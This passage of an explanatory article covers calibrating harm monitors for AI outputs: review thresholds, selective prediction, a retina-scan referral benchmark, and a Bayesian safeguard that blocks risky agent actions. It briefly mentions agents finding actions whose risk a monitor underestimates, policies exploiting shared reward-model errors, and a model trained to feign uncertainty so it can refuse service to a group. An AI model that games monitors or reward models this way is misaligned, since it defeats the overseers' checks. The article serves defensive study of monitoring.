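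Suppose the monitor estimates a 0.5% probability of harm for each of 10,000 outputs. The operator expects 50 harmful outputs to cost 5,000 and therefore skips the reviews, which would cost 10,000. If 2% are actually harmful, the 200 missed ones cost 20,000.

Within-mode sampling can change this result only by moving outputs across the 1% threshold. For small probabilities, averaging over a Gaussian logit with variance v multiplies the probability by about e^(v/2), so raising it from 0.5% to 1% requires a variance of about 1.4. If sampling added slightly more variance than that to every output, the operator would review everything and pay 10,000. Lowering the threshold to 0.4% would also make the operator review everything, without any sampling.

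Sampling is more useful if it raises the reported chance of harm for the outputs that are actually harmful. Suppose it raises 2,000 outputs above 1%, including 150 of the 200 harmful ones. The reviews cost 2,000 and the 50 missed harmful outputs cost 5,000, for a total of 7,000. If the 2,000 were chosen at random, they would include only about 40 harmful outputs, and the total would be 18,000. Sampling can also make decisions worse. If it raises an output's reported chance of harm from a correct 0.6% to 1.2%, the operator pays for a review that isn't worth its cost.

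These calculations assume that reviewers catch every harmful output. If they catch only 80%, a review saves 80p on average, and the threshold rises to 1.25%. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about deploying AI agents in companies, treats human review as part of the system under evaluation and considers reliability, oversight and cost together.

### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise passes the case on. Rabanser describes a rule for this that Chow worked out in 1957. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, the system minimizes its expected loss by abstaining whenever the chance of error is above c. With the figures above, c is 0.01, so the system should answer only when it is at least 99% sure.

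*GLiDE* (2026), which presents a small decision model trained with help from larger reasoning models, distinguishes two ways of passing a case on. In deferral, the user applies a threshold after the model makes its prediction, and can change the threshold at any time. In explicit abstention, "I don't know" is one of the possible answers, and the model learns from its training data when to choose it. Weight sampling matters mostly for deferral, because deferral depends directly on the predicted probabilities.

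Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, so its risk at full coverage is 10%. If the 800 most confident answers contain 40 errors, its risk at 80% coverage is 5%. With a perfect ranking, the 100 wrong answers would be the least confident, and risk would be zero at 90% coverage. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage, and a smaller area under it is better.

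The curve depends only on how the model ranks its answers, so with two classes a fitted temperature leaves it unchanged. The user still has to choose a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the central problem as meeting a limit on risk while answering as many questions as possible. Well-calibrated probabilities make that easier.

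Rabanser divides the gap between a real curve and a perfect one into five parts: noise in the outcomes, limits of the model, ranking errors, the small size of the test sample, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Within-mode sampling is most likely to help with ranking errors.

For language models, alternatives to sampling also include confidence measures that need only one set of weights. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) has a model check its own answers and uses the result to measure confidence. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B's error at 80% coverage was 27.1% with self-checking, compared with 36.9% using the average log likelihood of the answer. Self-checking also raised the share of questions the model could answer with a 10% error rate from 0.9% to 46.3%. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a simpler measure based on summed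 log likelihood did better, with an error of 37.5% at 80% coverage, compared with 39.5% for self-checking.

Better confidence estimates don't help much if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small model could pass its least confident answers to a larger one, Gemma 4 31B. The study found no difference between using a learned rule to choose these answers and simply choosing those with the lowest top probability. Every interval for the difference in combined accuracy lay between a loss of 0.48 percentage points and a gain of 0.41. The two models were rarely split between a right and a wrong answer on the same prompt, so no rule could have gained much.

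### Referring eye scans to a doctor

An older benchmark, *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022), tests deferral with the kinds of ensemble compared here. The researchers trained networks on 35,126 retina photographs from the United States to detect sight-threatening diabetic eye disease. They had each method refer the images it was least certain about to a medical expert, and scored its predictions on the rest. They tested the methods on more American images and on 2,929 images from India, which were taken of different patients with different equipment.

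Each ensemble had three networks. The sampling methods averaged five predictions per network, so their ensembles used 15 evaluations per image. In the table, the variational ensemble uses a Gaussian over the weights with an independent spread for each weight.

| Method | US accuracy, none referred | US accuracy, half referred | India accuracy, none referred | India accuracy, half referred | India ECE, none referred |
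|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 0.13 |
| Single network with dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 0.09 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 0.08 |
| Dropout ensemble | 91.6% | 97.8% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 0.09 |
| Variational ensemble | 87.8% | 95.4% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 0.06 |

On the American images, the dropout ensemble did best. But a single network with dropout also beat the deep ensemble, so dropout's effect on training may account for much of the advantage. Another test supports this explanation. Among networks trained without images of severe disease and then tested on severe cases, a single dropout network recognized 86.4% of the cases and the dropout ensemble 87.4%, compared with 74.4% for a plain network and 74.5% for the deep ensemble. The benchmark doesn't include networks trained with dropout but run without it, so it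 doesn't show how much the sampling itself contributed.

The plain networks also gave poor probabilities. On the American images, the single network had a negative log likelihood of 1.27 and the deep ensemble 0.60, both worse than the 0.49 from predicting the overall disease rate of 19% for every image. Training gave extra weight to the rarer diseased images, which may have distorted the probabilities, and the comparison includes no ensemble with a fitted temperature. A temperature on the final prediction wouldn't change which images each method refers, though, so the accuracies in the table would stay the same.

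The methods ranked differently on the Indian images than on the American ones, so a hospital that chose its method on American data would have chosen badly for India. Referring half of the Indian images raised the dropout ensemble's accuracy by 0.4 points and the variational ensemble's by 6.7, although the variational ensemble had been the least accurate of the three ensembles on American images. The methods' ECEs on the Indian images differed much less than their gains from referral.

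Standard diagnostic scores didn't reveal the problem either. The deep ensemble's AUROC for detecting disease was 94.2% on Indian images, higher than its 90.3% on American ones. But when it referred the 70% of Indian images it was least certain about, its AUROC on the rest fell to 67.4%. Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods, referring these images by uncertainty was no better than referring them at random. This seems too harsh for the deep ensemble, whose accuracy on the remaining images rose from 87.5% to 90.1%. AUROC is also hard to compare across referral rates, because each rate leaves a different set of images. Still, the uncertainty estimates were clearly unreliable as a warning of unfamiliar images. When used to tell Indian images from American ones, they had an AUROC of 41.7% for the deep ensemble and 39.5% for the dropout ensemble. Both are below 50%, so the ensembles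 tended to be more certain about the unfamiliar Indian images.

The most practical finding is that choosing the training settings on validation images from both countries clearly improved referral on the Indian test set, even though the models weren't trained on any Indian images. The validation set included only 733 Indian images. Labeling a few hundred images from the place of use may therefore be a better first step than adding samples around each ensemble member.

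### Proposals for AI safety

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains uncertainty estimates to policymakers. To show why probabilities matter, it describes a doctor who sees a 0.1% chance of disease on one scan and 30% on another. A classifier would label neither scan as diseased, but the doctor would probably order further tests for the second patient.

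They recommend deep ensembles only with reservations, because nobody can verify in advance that the members won't share a wrong answer on a particular input. They therefore advise against relying on an ensemble where users need to trust the system to recognize when it is likely to fail. They see exact Bayesian inference as the principled alternative, but large networks require approximations that lack its guarantee. Even a close approximation may not be enough, since one such method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, predicted badly on corrupted images.

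SCAI's *Question 1*, an undated page on a Singapore government site, lists uncertainty quantification among the methods needed for trustworthy AI and calls for systems that can recognize and communicate the limits of their knowledge. This is a research goal, and an operator who wants to apply it still has to choose a score and a threshold.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a safeguard that checks each action before an AI agent takes it and blocks the action if the risk of harm is too high. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, all consistent with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the correct member predicts. Using the highest estimate of harm avoids this, because that estimate can't be lower than the correct member's.

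Since some theories are more plausible than others, the proposal uses Bayesian posterior probabilities to decide which ones to consider. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps theory i if

P(i | D) ≥ α × (total posterior probability of theory i and all theories ranked above it)

The safeguard then blocks the action if any remaining theory gives a probability of harm above the limit. Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2% and 30%. The Bayesian average is 0.7%, so a rule with a 1% limit on the average would allow the action. At α = 0.01, all three theories remain, and the safeguard blocks the action because the third theory's estimate of 30% is above the limit. At α = 0.05, the safeguard drops the third theory and allows the action.

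Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest remaining estimate is never below the true chance of harm. The result holds even if the data are not independent samples from one fixed distribution, but it requires a countable set of theories that includes the true one.

The guarantee can make the safeguard very cautious. In a test, a simulated agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and an explosion ended the run if a reward was too large. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the safeguard prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. Values in between performed about as well as a limit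 on the ordinary Bayesian average. The test was small enough for the program to calculate the posterior exactly.

### Which hypotheses each kind of sampling supplies

Bengio and colleagues define a theory as an explanation of how the data arose, which could be much broader than one setting of a network's weights. Each ensemble member could still serve as a rough substitute for a theory. The safeguard would then depend on whether any member predicts the harm.

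Suppose only 5% of training runs end at a mode that predicts a particular harm. An ensemble of five independently trained members has a 23% chance of including at least one such network. Twenty members have a 64% chance, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. Drawing 100 samples around each of five members leaves the chance at 23% if the samples make roughly the same predictions as the original networks. The proposal therefore needs much more between-mode diversity than a typical ensemble of five provides.

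Within-mode sampling could help with a different kind of hypothesis, that a feature absent from the training data signals harm. The weights for such a feature can vary freely from sample to sample, like the weights for edge pixels that are always zero in training. Some of the sampled models may then predict harm when the feature first appears. Last-layer sampling can do this only if the earlier layers already compute the feature.

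However, the highest estimate among many samples tends to rise with the number of samples. Suppose the logits of samples around one member are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that corresponds to a 0.5% chance of harm. The highest of 100 samples would typically be about 6%, and the highest of 1,000 about 11%. The safeguard would block more actions just because someone ran the sampler for longer. The posterior condition is meant to exclude implausible theories, but ensemble members and samples don't come with the posterior probabilities needed to apply it. In the SWAG and Laplace experiments, researchers tuned the width of the samples to improve the average prediction, so there is little reason to trust their most extreme values.

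Bengio and colleagues list approximation error and excessive caution as open problems. They also ask how to stop an agent from finding actions whose risk the estimator underestimates. This would be hard to do with an ensemble, since policies trained against reward-model ensembles have already exploited errors that all the members shared.

### How a calibrated report can mislead

Good calibration on average can hide large errors on rare cases. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 outputs have a 0.5% chance of harm and the other 100, all about an unusual topic, have a 50% chance. If the monitor reports 0.5% for everything, its average calibration error is about 0.5 percentage points. But about 50 of the unusual outputs are harmful. If missing a harmful output is 100 times as bad as having to review an output, missing those 50 is 50 times as bad as reviewing all 100.

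The satellite-image task in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* shows the same effect in real data. The deep ensemble's ECE was 0.128 overall but 0.271 in the region where it was least accurate. Adding SWAG to every member hardly changed either figure. An ensemble with last-layer Laplace approximations was slightly underconfident overall but clearly overconfident in its worst region, where its ECE was 0.123. It was also less accurate than the deep ensemble, so its lower ECE didn't make it the better choice.

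Averages can also hide deliberate changes. Rabanser shows that a company could train a model to keep high overall accuracy but report low confidence for a chosen group of people, then use that "uncertainty" as a reason to refuse them service. Checking calibration within each group makes this easier to detect.

Faulty labels can give all the members the same error. Suppose the people who label outputs don't recognize a certain kind of dangerous chemical advice and mark it as harmless. Every member can then learn to assign this advice a very low probability of harm, and most samples around each member will do the same. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem in their framework, where one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are correct, both fit the data equally well, so more data doesn't favor the true theory. The safeguard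 has to keep both theories, but networks trained on the records may all learn the one about records.

Calibration tests also go out of date. Suppose a monitor correctly gave some outputs of a language model a 0.5% probability of being harmful. A new version of the model produces the same kinds of output, but harmful ones are four times as common relative to harmless ones. The correct probability is now about 2%, which is the worse case in the opening example. The monitor still reports 0.5%, and its members may agree as closely as before. The operator needs labeled outputs from the new version to correct the error, because neither a temperature fitted to the old version's outputs nor sampling around the monitor's weights will correct it.

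### What to include in an uncertainty report

A useful report starts with the data: which model version produced the outputs, when, how people selected and labeled them, and how they differ from the cases the system will handle in use. It includes a proper score as well as ECE, and results for the groups where mistakes would be most harmful. If the probabilities will determine which cases people review, it also includes the risk-coverage curve and the reviewers' error rate.

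Error bars matter most for rare harms. Suppose five of 1,000 test outputs with a reported probability of 0.5% turn out to be harmful. The observed rate matches the reported one, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, so the true rate could still be above a 1% threshold. With 50 harmful outputs among 10,000, the interval narrows to about 0.37% to 0.66%. Finding no harmful outputs in a small test is weak evidence, because a test needs about 300 outputs, all harmless, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

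The error bars should also include variation between training runs. Band and colleagues averaged their ensemble results over six ensembles but drew every ensemble's members from the same six networks, so their standard errors are probably too small for the same reason as those of Jordahn and colleagues. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* is more careful on this point. It reports no interval for the difference between the combined system and the small model alone, so it does not claim that they differ.

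An uncertainty report should include the number of ensemble members, samples per member and evaluations per prediction. Without these numbers, "an ensemble of 20" could mean 20 independent networks or 20 samples around one network. The report should also include whether the members were pretrained separately and whether a temperature or sampling width was fitted, and if so, on which data.

For the decision about reviews, a short report might give these facts:

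- **System:** five separately trained networks, each evaluated once per output, with one temperature fitted to 2,000 labeled outputs from the current model version.
- **Overall result:** of 10,000 other outputs from the same version, 6,000 received a probability below 1%. Eighteen of these were harmful, a rate of 0.30% with a 95% interval of 0.18% to 0.47%.
- **Medical advice:** 200 of the 6,000 gave medical advice, and three of those were harmful. The rate is 1.5%, with an interval of 0.3% to 4.3%.

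If reviewers catch every harmful output, these figures support skipping review for most of the 6,000 outputs, but not for medical advice. The operator should keep reviewing medical advice until more data show that the rate is below 1%.
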